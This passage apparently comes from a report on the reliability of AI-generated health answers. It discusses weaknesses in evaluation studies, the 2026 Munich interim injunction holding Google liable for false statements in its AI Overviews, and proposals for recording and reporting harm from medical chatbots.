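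The human ratings are weaker evidence without figures on how often the raters agreed. If two doctors often disagree about whether an answer is safe, a small difference between two systems may reflect who rated them. Automatic ratings had a similar gap, as only 15 of the 41 studies that used a language model as a judge reported any measure against its biases.

These counts include only what researchers reported. Some researchers may have run checks they did not describe, and companies may test their products without publishing the results. But Zhao and colleagues searched for terms such as "hallucination", "safety" and "citation correctness", which probably favoured studies that had tested these things. Many of the systems used a fixed collection of documents instead of the open web, where dead links and advertisements make retrieval harder.

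For systems already in use, Zhao and colleagues suggest logging incidents, recording versions, and regularly testing retrieval and whether sources support the claims. Developers should decide in advance which results would make them return to an earlier version, because monitoring helps little if nobody acts on it. The researchers base these suggestions on the gaps they found and have not tested them as a checklist.

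### The Munich ruling

In LG München I (2026), a case about who is responsible for false statements in AI overviews, a regional court in Munich ordered Google on 28 May to stop repeating claims that two related publishers ran subscription scams. Google's AI Overviews had connected the publishers to other companies, and the court found that this connection did not come from the underlying web pages.

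The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they evaluate and combine other people's pages into something new, while a list of links only points to those pages. The legal protections for search engines and hosting services therefore did not apply. The court also held that Google could check the overviews, at least by comparing each one with its source pages. Google had not done this even after the publishers complained.

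Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the overview read as a complete answer and carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. Being able to disprove a statement does not normally free the person who made it from liability. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

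The decision is an interim injunction about the reputation of two companies, not a final judgment about medical harm. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. The case entry in Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists the injunction as in force and does not mention an appeal. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, but that appeal is in a separate case, from Hamm, about unfair competition.

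A patient who took a wrong dose would have to bring a different kind of claim, and the Munich court did not decide whether it could succeed. Menczer and his co-authors think the court's reasoning applies to any system that rewrites its sources into new statements, including chatbots that answer health questions. They want lawmakers to extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance.

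### Harm that nobody reports

A court can consider a harmful answer only if someone notices it and can show what it said. The publishers had screenshots, but the doctors in the bromide case did not have the text. Menczer and his co-authors contrast this with ordinary medicine, where a doctor's advice is recorded in the patient's notes and a suspected side effect can lead to an official report. Regulators can combine these reports to find patterns that no single doctor would see.

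An exchange with a chatbot leaves no such trace, and users can't tell from its fluent wording that anything is wrong. Someone who receives a late diagnosis may never connect it with the answer that wrongly reassured them, and so may never complain.

Menczer and his co-authors propose that users should have a right to retrieve their own health conversations and show them to a doctor. Companies would report harmful exchanges as drug makers report side effects, and independent researchers would have continuing access to the systems. Menczer and his co-authors do not think company reports would be enough, because each company would decide for itself what counts as harm. They also warn that a legal right of access may achieve little by itself. The European Union already requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data, but compliance has fallen well short of the law.

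A report about an answer based on a web search would also need to include the saved pages and ranked results, because nobody could tell from the conversation alone whether the system misread a good source or chose a bad one. Even then, the number of reports would not give an error rate, because many harmed patients would never link the harm to the answer, and nobody would know how many people had received a similar answer without coming to harm.
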